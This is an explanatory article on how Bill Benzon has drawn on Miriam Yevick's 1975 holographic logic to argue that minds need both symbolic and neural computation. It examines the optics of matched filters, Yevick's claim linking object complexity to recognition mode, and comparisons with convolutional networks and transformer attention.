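# Bill Benzon's use of Miriam Yevick's holographic logic to explain neural and symbolic computation

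## Benzon, Yevick and the two kinds of computing

Bill Benzon, an American cognitive scientist and literary scholar, argues that there are two kinds of computing, each suited to a different kind of object. One works on symbols by rules, and the other works through networks trained on examples. He concludes that a mind or a machine that has to deal with the whole world needs both. He takes the core of this argument from the mathematician Miriam Lipschutz Yevick, who published "Holographic or Fourier Logic" in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in December 1975. Yevick described a logic whose objects are patterns on transparencies and whose basic operations are those of holography. She held that a complex pattern, such as a Chinese character, is easiest to recognise whole, while a simple one, such as a rectangle, is easiest to identify from a short description. Benzon has drawn on the paper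 since the 1980s, and since 2020 he has used it in the debate over whether neural networks are enough for artificial intelligence.

Yevick (1924–2018) earned a doctorate in mathematics from MIT in 1947, corresponded with the physicist David Bohm in the 1950s and taught at Rutgers University. She came to the subject as a mathematician interested in holography and worked outside the AI research of her day.

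Benzon's partner in the early work was David Hays (1928–1995), a linguist who had led research on machine translation at the RAND Corporation and helped to found computational linguistics, the study of language with computer models. In the introduction to *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, a working paper of January 2025, Benzon writes that he has good mathematical intuitions but lacks the technical skill to carry Yevick's work further. Hays used to supply that skill. Since Hays is dead, Benzon has turned to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Several of his recent texts on Yevick consist largely of Claude's replies, so a sentence in one of them may be Benzon's, Claude's or Yevick's, and their claims sometimes differ.

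### Symbols and networks

Symbolic computation applies explicit rules to strings of symbols, one step at a time. For example, to add two long numbers on paper, you add the rightmost digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry any remaining digit, and repeat with the next column to the left. Anyone who follows the rules gets the right answer, even without a feeling for numbers, so a machine can do it.

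Neural computation is processing by networks of simple units trained on data. Scientific American describes such networks as layers of nodes with weighted connections, which training adjusts so that the network can recognise patterns. A phone uses neural computation when it gathers all the photographs of one person into an album. No programmer wrote a rule for that person's face. What the network has learned about faces is spread over a great many weights, and nobody can read it as a list of steps.

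Benzon calls each of these a computational regime, meaning a general style of computing. He puts holograms and neural networks in the same regime. Yevick's 1975 paper is about holograms, so the pairing is Benzon's addition.

The two regimes also go with different kinds of memory. An ordinary computer finds an item by its address. An associative memory instead takes part of the content, or something similar, and returns the rest, as the first few notes of a song bring back the tune. Benzon draws this contrast in his own part of *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (2026), a dialogue with Claude. He adds that neurons seem to store and compute at once, and that this puzzled John von Neumann, after whom the standard computer design is named, in his last book, *The Computer and the Brain*.

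### The hologram as a memory

The physicist Dennis Gabor invented holography in 1947, while trying to improve the electron microscope, and published the idea in 1948. Benzon's 2023 essay on Yevick wrongly dates the invention to 1951. Good holograms of solid objects became possible only with the laser, in the 1960s.

To make a hologram, an experimenter splits a laser beam in two. One half lights the object, which scatters the light onto a photographic plate. The other half, the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. The two sets of waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, and the plate records the resulting pattern of microscopic light and dark lines. The developed plate looks like a grey smear. But when the experimenter shines the reference beam through it again, the pattern bends the light into the same wave that came off the object, and a viewer sees the object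 in depth.

Several features of this process resemble memory. Light from each point of the object reaches every part of the plate, so a broken-off piece still gives the whole image, with less detail and a narrower view. One plate can hold many recordings, laid on top of one another. Most suggestively, the reference beam does not have to be plain light. An experimenter can record the light from two objects against each other, and afterwards light from either one acts as a cue that brings up an image of the other. Light from only part of the first object will bring up a fainter and noisier image of the second. The light passes through the entire plate at once, so there is no need to search the recordings one by one. Yevick called this "one-shot" access, as Benzon notes in *Are at least some large language models holographic memory*.

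Some brain researchers were drawn to the resemblance between holograms and memory. Karl Pribram, a neuroscientist at Stanford, had worked with Karl Lashley, who trained rats to run mazes and then removed pieces of their cortex. The rats' performance declined roughly with the amount of tissue removed, and Lashley could find no single spot that held the memory. A damaged hologram degrades in a similar way. Pribram proposed a holographic account of memory in *Languages of the Brain* (1971). In Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, published a holographic model of recall in 1968. Given a fragment of a signal, the model would play back what had followed it. A year later he and his colleagues David Willshaw and Peter Buneman described a network of simple switches that also worked as an associative memory, but without holography.

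Neuroscientists today do not think that the brain stores memories as literal holograms, and nobody has found anything in it that acts as a reference beam. The standard account is that the brain stores memories by changing connections spread across many neurons, which also explains why a fragment can trigger recall of a whole memory and why memories can survive some brain damage.

### Artificial intelligence in 1975

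Meanwhile, AI research was going the other way. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in the year Yevick's paper appeared. In their award lecture, they proposed that a system that builds and transforms symbol structures has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called this the physical symbol system hypothesis. "Sufficient" means that a large enough machine of this sort, properly organised, could be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a system of this sort.

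Yevick did not dispute that symbols are needed. Her result is relevant only in a limited way to the claim that they are sufficient, because it concerns which method identifies an object more readily, not what a symbolic machine could do with unlimited time and memory. Few people in AI were looking for such a result. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, their critique of simple neural networks, in 1969, and practical methods for training networks with several layers came into wide use only in the 1980s.

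### How Benzon came back to Yevick

Benzon learned of Yevick's 1975 paper through the philosopher John Haugeland, who mentioned it in a 1978 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* examining the view that thinking is symbol processing. The journal published the article with comments from other scholars. Pribram's comment also mentioned the paper, and Yevick contributed a comment of her own. In a 2022 blog post, *Visionary Papers at the edge of the coming Diamond Age*, Benzon first wrote that he had learned of Yevick from Pribram's *Languages of the Brain* (1971). He added a correction two days later, after noticing that the book came out before Yevick's paper.

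His use of her work runs as follows:

- 1987: Benzon and Hays publish "Metaphor, Recognition, and Neural Process", which builds on Pribram's neural holography. They suggest that the brain makes a metaphor by filtering one concept through another, so that "Achilles" passed through "lion" leaves the fighting fury that the two have in common.
- 1988: In "Principles and Development of Natural Intelligence" the two propose five principles of how minds work and rest the fourth on Yevick. They give the name "Yevick's law" to her claim about simple and complex objects.
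- June 2020: Benzon reprints the abstract of the 1975 paper and a passage from the 1988 one on his blog, New Savanna. OpenAI had just presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and people on Twitter were arguing over whether such networks needed symbolic parts.
- May 2022: He nominates Yevick's paper in reply to the scientist Michael Nielsen, who had listed visionary papers and asked for more by women. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Miriam Yevick on why both symbols and networks are necessary*, gives long extracts from her 1978 comment, though the reference list misdates it to 1968.
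- 9 October 2023: The web magazine 3 Quarks Daily publishes his essay on her ideas and legacy, "Next Year in Jerusalem".
- January 2024: He compares her paper with one by three leading figures in neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.
- 3 January 2025: *What Miriam Yevick Saw* appears. It comes from seven sessions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 22 and 27 December 2024.
- February 2026: In *Chess, Language, and AI @3QD* (2026), dated 23 February, Benzon calls Yevick's paper "the crucial document" for understanding intelligence under limited resources. The next day he posts *Three Principles of Intelligence (That Aren't Principles of Computation)* (2026), which Claude 4.5 drafted. Both lines of thought go into a working paper of 28 February, *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
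- 14 April 2026: The dialogue on arithmetic and language appears, with a long stretch on Yevick, most of it in Claude's words.

The 2025 working paper should be read with some caution. Claude wrote its opening summary and, by Benzon's account, more of the words than he did. Benzon signs it alone because he can take intellectual responsibility for it and Claude cannot. Claude did not have the full text of Yevick's article for most of the sessions. Benzon realised this only after the main discussion, then uploaded the article and asked for a review. Claude concluded that the discussion still held up, but this is mild reassurance at best because Claude was checking its own earlier answers. Its agreement in the earlier sessions also cannot count as an independent reading of Yevick's mathematics.

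Benzon's wording has also grown firmer. In 2020 he wrote that Yevick's holographic logic seemed to him similar to neural networks in spirit and, in some respects, in mathematics. On LessWrong he wrote that neural networks exemplify her logic, "literally so" in the case of convolutional networks, the type long standard in image recognition. By February 2026 he was crediting Yevick herself with showing that neural processing is the most efficient regime for complex objects. In the April dialogue he speaks of "Yevick's proof", whereas in her abstract she offers "a tentative model". No new mathematics appeared in between, so readers who start with the 2026 texts will think she established more than her own words support.

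### The comparison with Bengio, LeCun and Hinton

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award and published their joint lecture in 2021 as "Deep Learning for AI". "Deep Learning for AI" distinguishes a paradigm inspired by logic, in which step-by-step reasoning is the essence of intelligence, from one inspired by the brain, in which learning from data is. Benzon recognises Yevick's two modes in these paradigms. But in the 2024 comparison and again in *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, he finds no link in the lecture between the kind of object and the kind of computing. The laureates describe two ways to build an intelligent machine, but they do not say that one class of things suits the first and another suits the second. Without that link, the two approaches look like rival ways to do the same thing.

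Benzon is right about objects, but the laureates do distinguish between kinds of task. They write that deep learning has done best at perception and other quick, intuitive work, and that its use for deliberate reasoning in several steps is still at an early stage. This is fairly close to Yevick's division. They differ from Benzon mainly in expecting neural networks to learn deliberate reasoning too, while he thinks it calls for symbolic machinery.

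### Why hardly anyone cites her

Benzon reports in the 2025 working paper that he has looked for references to Yevick in the current literature since the release of GPT-3 and has found none. He had some reason to expect them, because Yevick's logic rests on Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves and is closely tied to the mathematics of convolution. AlexNet, the network that set off the present boom, used a convolutional design to win an image-recognition contest in 2012. Benzon concedes that this connection is weak, since Fourier analysis is used throughout science and using it doesn't require citing Yevick.

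He then considers three explanations. The first is that he and Hays overvalued her work, in which case much of what he has written about it is "between misleading and wrong". The second is that the work is valuable and everyone else has failed to see it. He finds this tempting but unproductive, and cannot bring himself to believe it. He prefers the third, that the paper got lost. It came out at the height of symbolic AI, and Yevick framed it in terms of an optical medium that was still fairly new and had no practical use in AI. Neural networks, which might have given the paper an audience, were at an early stage.

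This explanation fits the 1970s well, although even then the paper had a few readers, including Haugeland and Pribram. It fits the following decades less well, when neural networks had come back and Benzon and Hays had put Yevick's idea into print again. It also doesn't rule out the first explanation, since a paper can be both lost and overvalued. Benzon himself asks why anyone should think Yevick's ideas are relevant if research has advanced so far without her. He answers that they offer a way to say explicitly what intelligence is, which he thinks the field still cannot do.

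## How Yevick linked an object's complexity to the way it is recognised

Yevick's claim about simple and complex objects rests on the matched filter, an optical device that finds a known pattern in a scene. The engineer Anthony VanderLugt published a holographic version in 1964. Yevick asked which patterns such a device recognises well, and compared its performance with the length of each pattern's description in symbols.

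### Recognising a pattern with a hologram

The device relies on the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into regular stripes of every spacing and direction. It gives each set of stripes a complex number that records how strong the stripes are and where their crests fall (their phase). When laser light passes through a transparency of the picture and then a lens, the light in the lens's focal plane is the picture's Fourier transform.

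Call the known pattern f and its transform F, and call the scene g and its transform G. Recognition then takes four steps:

1. The experimenter puts the transparency of f in the laser beam and a photographic plate in the focal plane of the lens, so that the light F falls on the plate.
2. Film responds only to brightness, so on its own it would lose the phase. A tilted reference beam R therefore falls on the plate at the same time. The plate records |F + R|², which multiplies out to |F|² + |R|² + F·R̄ + F̄·R. The bar marks the complex conjugate, which is the same number with its phase reversed. The useful term is the last one, because it contains F̄.
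3. The experimenter develops the plate, puts it back, turns off the reference beam and replaces f with the scene g. The plate multiplies the incoming light G by everything it has recorded, and one part of the light that comes out is G·F̄·R. The factor R only steers this part to one side, clear of the rest.
4. A second lens turns G·F̄ back into a picture, which is the correlation of g with f.

For ordinary patterns the correlation is c(x) = Σ g(y + x) f(y), where y runs over the points of f. Computing it means sliding f across the scene g by a distance x, multiplying the two pictures point by point, and adding up the products. The total is large where the scene resembles f.

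If the scene is f itself, G·F̄ becomes F·F̄, or |F|², which is never negative because the phases cancel. All the stripes then have a crest at zero shift, where they add up to a bright spot called the autocorrelation spot. If f is elsewhere in the scene, the spot moves by the same distance, so it also shows where the pattern is.

The stripes no longer line up away from the centre. If f has a broad spectrum, meaning stripes of many different spacings at similar strength, they cancel very close to the centre and the spot is sharp. The spot is blurred when a few wide stripes dominate, because they stay aligned over a long distance.

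Benzon and Hays gave an example in their 1987 paper on metaphor, which Benzon quotes in *Are at least some large language models holographic memory*. Combining the hologram of a printed page with the image of one word produces the page with every occurrence of that word highlighted. They call this operation convolution, which is closely related to correlation but with one of the two pictures rotated 180 degrees. All the occurrences are highlighted at once, so access is "one-shot" across the positions on a page as well as across the recordings on a plate.

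### A worked example in one dimension

This example, which is not Yevick's, uses a row of thirteen numbers, all +1. To correlate the row with itself at a shift of one place, we write a second copy underneath, one place to the right, multiply the numbers that line up, and add the products. Twelve pairs line up, so the answer is 12. At a shift of two it is 11, and so on down to 1.

Now take the thirteen-element Barker sequence:

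+1 +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1

Ronald Hugh Barker proposed such sequences in 1953 as markers that a receiver could find reliably in a stream of digits. This one also gives 13 at zero shift, but at every other shift the products sum to 0 or 1.

| Shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen equal values | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Barker sequence | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

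The two rows illustrate Yevick's relation, because the one that is easier to describe is harder to match reliably. The equal row has a diffuse spot. A match that is one place out scores 12 instead of 13, and a little noise would hide the difference. The Barker sequence has a sharp spot, so a near miss is easy to tell from a match. But "thirteen pluses" describes the equal row completely, while the Barker sequence has to be spelled out as five pluses, two minuses, two pluses, then minus, plus, minus, plus.

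The same thing happens with her own patterns, which were thin white figures on a black background. Suppose the outline of a square is 100 line widths across. If a copy is slid sideways over it by five line widths, the top and bottom edges still mostly overlap, so nearly half the original overlap remains. After a slide of fifty line widths, a quarter remains. A Chinese character consists of many short strokes. Once the slide is longer than a stroke, that stroke no longer overlaps itself, and only accidental overlaps with other strokes are left.

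### Yevick's holographic logic

In the abstract of the 1975 paper, Yevick builds her logic from two primitive operations, recording a hologram (steps 1 and 2 above) and filtering through it (steps 3 and 4). She combines these to express other operations and sketches an algebra of sets. The abstract also lists, but does not define, four concepts of the logic: holographic identity, equality, containment and "association". The interpretations below are therefore based on the optics and her later commentary.

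A pattern that passes through its own hologram gives the full autocorrelation spot, so the spot is a natural test of identity. The test is less reliable when one pattern contains another. Gabor's *Holographic System for Subject Recognition* (1973), an IBM-owned patent he first filed in the 1960s, described a machine for reading printed characters. Each letter's hologram recorded the letter against a code of six bright points, so that showing the letter to the plate later brought up its code. Gabor noticed that an "E" could set off the code for "F" at full strength, because an "E" is an "F" with an extra bar at the bottom and so contains everything the "F" hologram responds to. An "F" only partly matches the "E" hologram, since it lacks that bar. A test of equality would presumably need a full match in both directions.

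Gabor's remedy was to alter the letter used to make the hologram. For "F", he added the bottom bar of the "E" as a negative, by delaying its light by half a wavelength. The bar in an "E" then reduces the brightness of its response, while the response to an "F" is unaffected. The hologram for "F" therefore depends on the letters it has to exclude as well as on "F" itself.

In 1978 Yevick used "associated" as another word for "similar", so an object's associations are the stored patterns that respond when it appears. She argued in her abstract that a logic that defines objects by their associations is closer to seeing than a description in strings of symbols is.

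### The 1978 commentary

Yevick made the claim most fully in *The two modes of identifying objects* (1978), her comment on Haugeland's article. Haugeland had contrasted knowing things through language-like representations with knowing them through skills that people cannot put into words. Yevick tied this contrast to the complexity of the object and cited von Neumann's remark that some objects are simpler than their descriptions.

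For concrete objects, Yevick's two modes are descriptive and holistic. She matched them to complexity because a complex object needs a long description but gives a sharp spot, while a simple one needs only a short description but gives a diffuse spot. She also said that a more complex face is more distinctive and easier to recall. The most complex object on her scale is totally random, with an infinitely long description and perfect holographic recognition. The simplest is a single sharp point, for which she said the opposite holds.

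She then imagined someone who meets an unknown object and has a store of familiar objects, a holographic device and a language. This person can look for a description of acceptable length, or use the device to pick out similar objects in the store. Which works better depends on how complex the object is.

Yevick speculated that thought moves constantly between the two modes. In her view, familiarity compacts a long description into a single unit, and analysis breaks a whole into describable parts. A child learning to read spells out a word letter by letter and later takes it in at a glance. A linguist may go the other way and work out rules for spellings that fluent readers simply recognise. Yevick identified mastery with compacting and new rational knowledge with analysis. The optics provides no evidence for or against this speculation.

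For abstract objects, such as numbers, the two modes are recursive and ostensive. Recursive identification generates the object by a rule, such as starting from zero and repeatedly adding one. Ostensive identification shows the object, as a shape on paper. Yevick took her example of showing from the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, who designed a language for talking to beings on other planets and whose first message would introduce the number n by sending n peeps. Yevick thought it important that a number, unlike a face, has no identity beyond the formal ways of representing or generating it. A face is the same face whether one describes it or recognises it.

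Yevick used this to interpret Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Gödel gave every formula a code number, so statements about numbers could also serve as statements about formulas. In her reading, the argument depends on identifying numerals in two disconnected ways, as marks on paper and as members of a generated series. She concluded that minds need both a sequential and a holistic dimension to communicate or do formal mathematics.

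The reading is ingenious, but the two modes in Gödel's proof are connected by a computable rule that leads from each number to the code of its numeral, and the proof relies on that rule. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a program check the whole proof by symbol manipulation alone. Something must still distinguish the mark for zero from the other marks, but any reliable detector can do this, and entering the symbols on a keyboard avoids the problem.

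### Where description and sharpness come apart

Yevick's relation holds for squares and Chinese characters but fails for some equally ordinary patterns, such as the circle. A circle is at least as easy to describe as a square, yet it gives a fairly sharp spot because it has no straight edges to stay aligned. When a thin circle 100 line widths across slides over itself by five line widths in any direction, only about 6% of the overlap remains, compared with nearly half for the square moving along its sides.

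Shift-register sequences, which engineers use in radar and satellite navigation, are a more extreme case. One such sequence starts with any twenty binary digits that are not all zero. Each new digit is 0 if the sum of the digits 17 and 20 places back is even, and 1 if it is odd. This rule produces 1,048,575 digits before it repeats. If each 0 is replaced with −1 and the row is joined into a ring, its correlation with itself is 1,048,575 at zero shift and −1 at every other shift. (In an open row the other values typically run to some hundreds, still tiny beside the peak.) A sequence that can be described in a few lines therefore produces an almost perfectly sharp spot.

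Whether this refutes Yevick depends on what counts as a description. The standard formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the pattern. By that measure the shift-register sequence is simple and her claim is false.

Perhaps a description should count only if an observer could find it. This helps with some sequences. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains that a good pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no quick test can distinguish from a random one. The string has a short description, but an observer with limited computing power would never discover it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this precise by measuring how random a string is to an observer with limited time, and cryptographically secure generators score close to the maximum. Putting a time limit on the program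 in Kolmogorov's definition is not enough, because the short program that generates the string also runs fast. But shift-register sequences are still a counterexample. They are not secure, and a standard method, the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, recovers the twenty-place rule from forty consecutive digits.

Another option is to require that a description spell the pattern out piece by piece, as with the Barker sequence above. The shift-register sequence then has a very long description, with over half a million runs of equal digits, and Yevick's relation holds for it. But the relation now fails for a row of strictly alternating +1 and −1. Thirteen such values have to be spelled out one at a time, yet they correlate with themselves at 13, −12, 11, −10 and so on. A light detector registers −12 as brightly as 12, so the spot is far from sharp. To make the relation hold here too, descriptions would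 have to allow "repeat this" and forbid "add the digits 17 and 20 places back". A definition adjusted that finely comes close to measuring how broad the pattern's spectrum is, and a broad spectrum gives a sharp spot by definition. It also deprives the symbolic side of what it does best, which is getting a long result from a short rule.

Sharpness has a similar problem, because it depends on the filter as well as the object. If we keep only the changes in the row of thirteen equal values, we get +1 where the row begins and −1 just after it ends. The correlation of this pattern with itself is 2 at zero shift, 0 for the next twelve shifts, and −1 at the thirteenth. The blur is gone, though the object is as simple as before. In 1984 the optical engineers Joseph Horner and Peter Gianino described a filter that keeps only the phase of F̄, which reduces the dominance of the strongest stripes and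 sharpens the spot in much the same way. So a diffuse spot may only mean that the experimenter used the most basic kind of matched filter.

Yevick's single point raises a different difficulty. Its Fourier transform contains all stripes at equal strength, so its autocorrelation spot is as sharp as possible. But a scene that passes through the hologram of a point comes out unchanged, because every bright part of it matches. Yevick is right that a hologram is no use for identifying a point, but this is because everything else matches too, not because the spot is diffuse. As Gabor's "E" and "F" also show, a sharp spot indicates where the match is, but not whether another object would have matched just as well.

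Matched filters also cope poorly with rotation and changes of size. If a pattern is 100 line widths across, turning it by a little over one degree moves its outermost strokes by a full line width, so they miss their counterparts. Enlarging it by 2% does the same. Tiziani, Beyeler and Witz, in *Opto-electronic pattern recognition system*, used optics to sort the grains in photographic film by shape, and had to develop a special filtering procedure because the grains lay at all angles. Yevick's best cases for holistic recognition include faces, which people recognise at many distances and angles. A single matched filter cannot do that, so human face recognition must involve a good deal more than the mechanism she analysed.

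### Did Yevick prove that both regimes are necessary?

In *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, Benzon notes that the 1975 paper made the argument only for vision. Yevick extended the idea to thinking in general in 1978, and he and Hays did so in 1988, but as far as he knows the mathematics for this "has yet to be done". He was even more cautious in reply to a reader of *Are at least some large language models holographic memory*: "She may have been on to something and she may not have been."

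*LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (April 2026) contains a "proof" that is supposed to show that the world requires both regimes, "Not contingently necessary, but logically so". In that dialogue, Claude goes further and attributes the necessity to the structure of reality, which no engineering can get round.

The 2025 account is the right one. Complex objects may be easier to recognise holistically, but symbolic computation can still recognise them. Correlation consists of multiplication and addition, which a digital computer can do step by step using explicit rules. The fast Fourier transform, widely known since 1965, lets it do this efficiently. Conversely, Pavlov (1999), in *Construction of fuzzy logic by optical techniques*, used Fourier holography to build a form of logical inference in which statements can be partly true.

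Claude's analogy in the April dialogue suggests the same conclusion. Claude compares choosing between the regimes to choosing between addition and multiplication, and says that arithmetic needs both. But Claude also concedes that multiplication is repeated addition. A machine that can only add can therefore still multiply, just more slowly.

Claude also attributes to Yevick the point that a string of words from which one could reconstruct a picture is not the picture. That is true, but a string that allows an exact reconstruction has lost no information, and a symbolic machine can work on it. The string may be very long, in which case the difficulty is again the amount of computation needed to process it.

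The kind of result Benzon has in mind would have to specify a class of objects and a class of machines, and show that those machines either cannot handle the objects or need vastly more resources than some other kind of machine. For example, Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that a simple network whose units each take input from only a fixed number of points cannot, with any choice of weights, tell whether a figure is all in one piece once figures are large enough. Yevick's result does not rule out any machine, and it does not show how much a system would lose by using only one of her two modes.

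## From visual patterns to brains and language models

Yevick's 1975 argument concerned white figures on black transparencies. In *Principles and development of natural intelligence*, Benzon and Hays (1988) used it in a theory of how minds evolved. Each of the theory's five principles corresponds to a part of the brain and a stage of evolution, and presupposes the earlier principles. Feeling first appears in vertebrates, coherence in reptiles and organised action in mammals. The fourth principle, which is based on Yevick's argument, first appears in primates, and the fifth, analysis through language, in humans.

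### Yevick's law

The law compares two ways of representing an object well enough to identify it. A propositional representation describes the object in symbols, while a Gestalt representation captures it as a whole, as a hologram does. In the passage that Benzon reprinted on his blog in 2020, he and Hays plot how complex each representation has to be against how complex the object is. As objects become more complex, the propositional curve rises and the Gestalt curve falls, so the two cross. A square, a circle or a cross needs only a simple description, but an equally good Gestalt has to be relatively complex. A relatively simple Gestalt is enough for a face or a Chinese character, but an equally precise description is more complex than the object itself.

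Yevick made a slightly different comparison, between the length of a description and the sharpness of the autocorrelation spot. Benzon and Hays hold the quality of the identification fixed and compare the effort each method takes, so for them the square's diffuse spot means that identifying it by its Gestalt takes a lot of effort. This step needs a separate argument, because an experimenter can easily sharpen the spot by keeping only the square's edges.

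The two curves also need a common unit. We can count the symbols in a description, but we can't measure a hologram's complexity by its size, because a hologram of a square takes up as much of the plate as one of a face. The reprinted passage doesn't explain how to measure the complexity of a Gestalt, so we can't use the law to determine which side of the crossing a given object lies on.

Its labels are a further trap for anyone who goes back to Yevick. Her four modes form a grid:

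| | Sequential | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete objects, such as faces | descriptive | holistic |
| Abstract objects, such as numbers | recursive | ostensive |

Benzon and Hays label "descriptive and holistic" analogue and "recursive and ostensive" digital. Those pairs are the rows of the grid, whereas its columns separate digital from analogue. The slip doesn't affect the curves, but it obscures Yevick's point that abstract objects also have a holistic mode.

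### The figural principle

Benzon and Hays say that objects in the middle region have no particularly simple representation of either kind and need an interweaving of both. The curves support only the first claim. Suppose a description takes 1 unit of effort for a simple object, 5 for a middling one and 9 for a complex one, while a Gestalt takes 9, 5 and 1 for the same objects. Choosing the easier method each time takes 1 unit for the simple and complex objects and 5 for the middling one. Using both methods would lower the 5 only if the object divides into parts that suit different methods. A page of Chinese print does, since its layout is easy to describe and its characters are easy to match.

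The figural principle is the claim that minds exploit such divisions. According to this principle, the mind puts "a propositional assemblage of local narrow band-width Gestalts" into a framework from a wide-band analysis of the whole, and each analysis checks the other. That is, the mind recognises small parts at a glance, works out in symbols how they fit together, and compares the result with its impression of the whole.

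A bicycle can illustrate this, though the example is not theirs. Its parts are wheels, a saddle and handlebars, and in the description the wheels stand in line with the saddle above and between them. A crate of spare parts would pass the test for parts but fail the test for the whole, while a wire sculpture with the right outline would pass only the test for the whole.

In *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, Benzon recalls that he and Hays were particularly concerned with natural language as a case between the two modes. In "I saw her duck", for example, the words and grammar allow "duck" to mean either a bird or a sudden movement, and the reader needs a sense of the whole situation to decide which.

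The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to defend. Yevick's optics is not evidence about which animals have the figural principle, and pigeons may be a counterexample. Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported in 1964 that pigeons could learn to sort photographs by whether they contained a person. Benzon and Hays could answer that a person is a complex object, for which a Gestalt is enough. Nobody can check that answer without a way to measure where objects lie on the curves.

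### Metaphor as filtering

A year before the 1988 paper, Benzon and Hays (1987) applied holography to metaphor in *Metaphor, recognition and neural process*. They followed I. A. Richards and Max Black, who held that a metaphor creates new meaning through the interaction of its two terms. Benzon and Hays proposed that this interaction happens when the brain filters one concept through the other. In their account, the syntax of the left hemisphere holds the two concepts in place while the right hemisphere, which handles images, extracts what they share.

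Benzon and Hays's main example is a passage in the *Iliad* that compares Achilles to a wounded lion. The likeness is in how they move, since the lion stands on four legs and fights with claws while Achilles stands on two and fights with a spear. To explain this, Benzon and Hays distinguish a focal schema, the stable core of a concept, from the residuals that vary it. A face with a neutral expression is a focal schema, and a smile is a residual. The metaphor works on the residuals of Achilles and the lion. Homer names the result, "proud heart and fighting fury", but his long description of the lion is what lets a listener feel it.

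This is persuasive as literary criticism, but a matched filter would not work this way. Its bright spot shows that two patterns match and where, but gives no picture of *what* they share. A filter would also find little overlap between a man and a lion until something had removed the bodies and left the movement, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve. Benzon and Hays conceded that no machine yet recognised the horses in a scene by this method.

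### The language model as a hologram

Benzon applied the idea to language models in *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?* He treats the 175 billion weights that he ascribes to the model behind ChatGPT as a hologram in which all the training texts are superposed. He regards training the model to predict the next word as a slow way of calculating how each word in its context correlates with all the others. The prompt acts as the reference beam, and the model must sweep the whole memory for each character of the answer (strictly, for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step). When a model rewrites plain prose in the manner of Hemingway, Benzon thinks it uses the Achilles mechanism, with style as a pattern of residuals over the content.

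Benzon presents the central idea tentatively. He calls the post "quick and dirty notes" and asks readers to treat the hologram as a metaphor for now, though he thinks it is ultimately more than that. He is less cautious about style, writing without offering evidence that language models "apply the same process to texts."

"Superposed" is a fair word for what training does. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a weight matrix by adding outer products, which are tables of every element of one vector multiplied by every element of another. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes recent work suggesting that transformers, the networks behind current language models, store associations in this form. The vectors are a layer's inputs and its errors, not texts. A sentence that the model already predicts well barely changes the weights, whereas an ideal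 holographic plate records a repeated scene at full strength each time.

The comparison of the prompt with a reference beam is weaker. A reference beam brings back what the experimenter recorded with it, but a prompt and its answer may both be sentences nobody has written before.

Only some models sweep through practically all their weights for every token. GPT-3 does, though its 96 layers run one after another, unlike light passing once through a holographic plate. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Benzon's qualifier "at least some" allows for this difference.

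Benzon has some support on style. In 2024 Kai Konen and colleagues recorded a language model's internal activity on texts in different styles, computed a vector for each style, and added it to the activity during writing to push new text towards that style. This fits the idea that style is a residual that can be separated from content, but not the filtering mechanism, since the researchers only had to add a vector.

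### How far convolutional networks resemble holograms

Benzon's boldest technical claim is that convolutional networks "literally" embody Yevick's holographic logic. The claim has a real basis, because a convolutional layer correlates a filter with an image, as Yevick's matched filter does.

The filters are very different, however. Yevick's hologram stores one whole pattern. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Benzon cites, starts with filters 11 pixels wide on images about 224 pixels wide. Their values come from training rather than from a picture of the target, and many end up responding to edges or patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger features. The last three of AlexNet's eight layers are not convolutional, and they contain more than nine tenths of its weights.

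Between layers, the network also applies a nonlinear step, which in AlexNet sets negative values to zero. Without it, two correlations in a row would amount to a single correlation with a larger filter, and the convolutional layers together would be equivalent to a bank of matched filters. Yevick's device has no nonlinear step between the hologram and the final spot.

These differences matter for Yevick's law because a network that learns to detect edges and corners has already removed much of the self-overlap that blurs a square's spot. So even if holograms handle simple shapes badly, neural networks may not.

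### Attention as retrieval from memory

Language models offer Benzon better support, through a mechanism called attention. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. From each token the model computes a query (what to look for), a key (what to match queries against) and a value (what to pass on). For a query x, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the result is

output = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(λ kᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(λ kⱼ·x)

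Here kᵢ·x measures the overlap between key and query, which is their correlation at zero shift. The second formula, softmax, turns the overlaps into shares aᵢ that add up to 1. When λ = 0, every value gets an equal share, and as λ grows, the output approaches the value whose key best matches the query.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that the attention formula is also the retrieval rule of an associative memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield had described a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy, but it holds only about 0.14 patterns per unit before retrieval becomes unreliable. Ramsauer and colleagues gave the network continuous values and a new update rule identical to the attention formula. The number of random patterns it can store now grows exponentially with their dimension, and it usually retrieves one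 in a single update, much like Yevick's "one-shot" access. Transformers seldom use attention to retrieve a single pattern, though. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in the early layers mostly averages over all the patterns, and in later layers over groups of similar ones.

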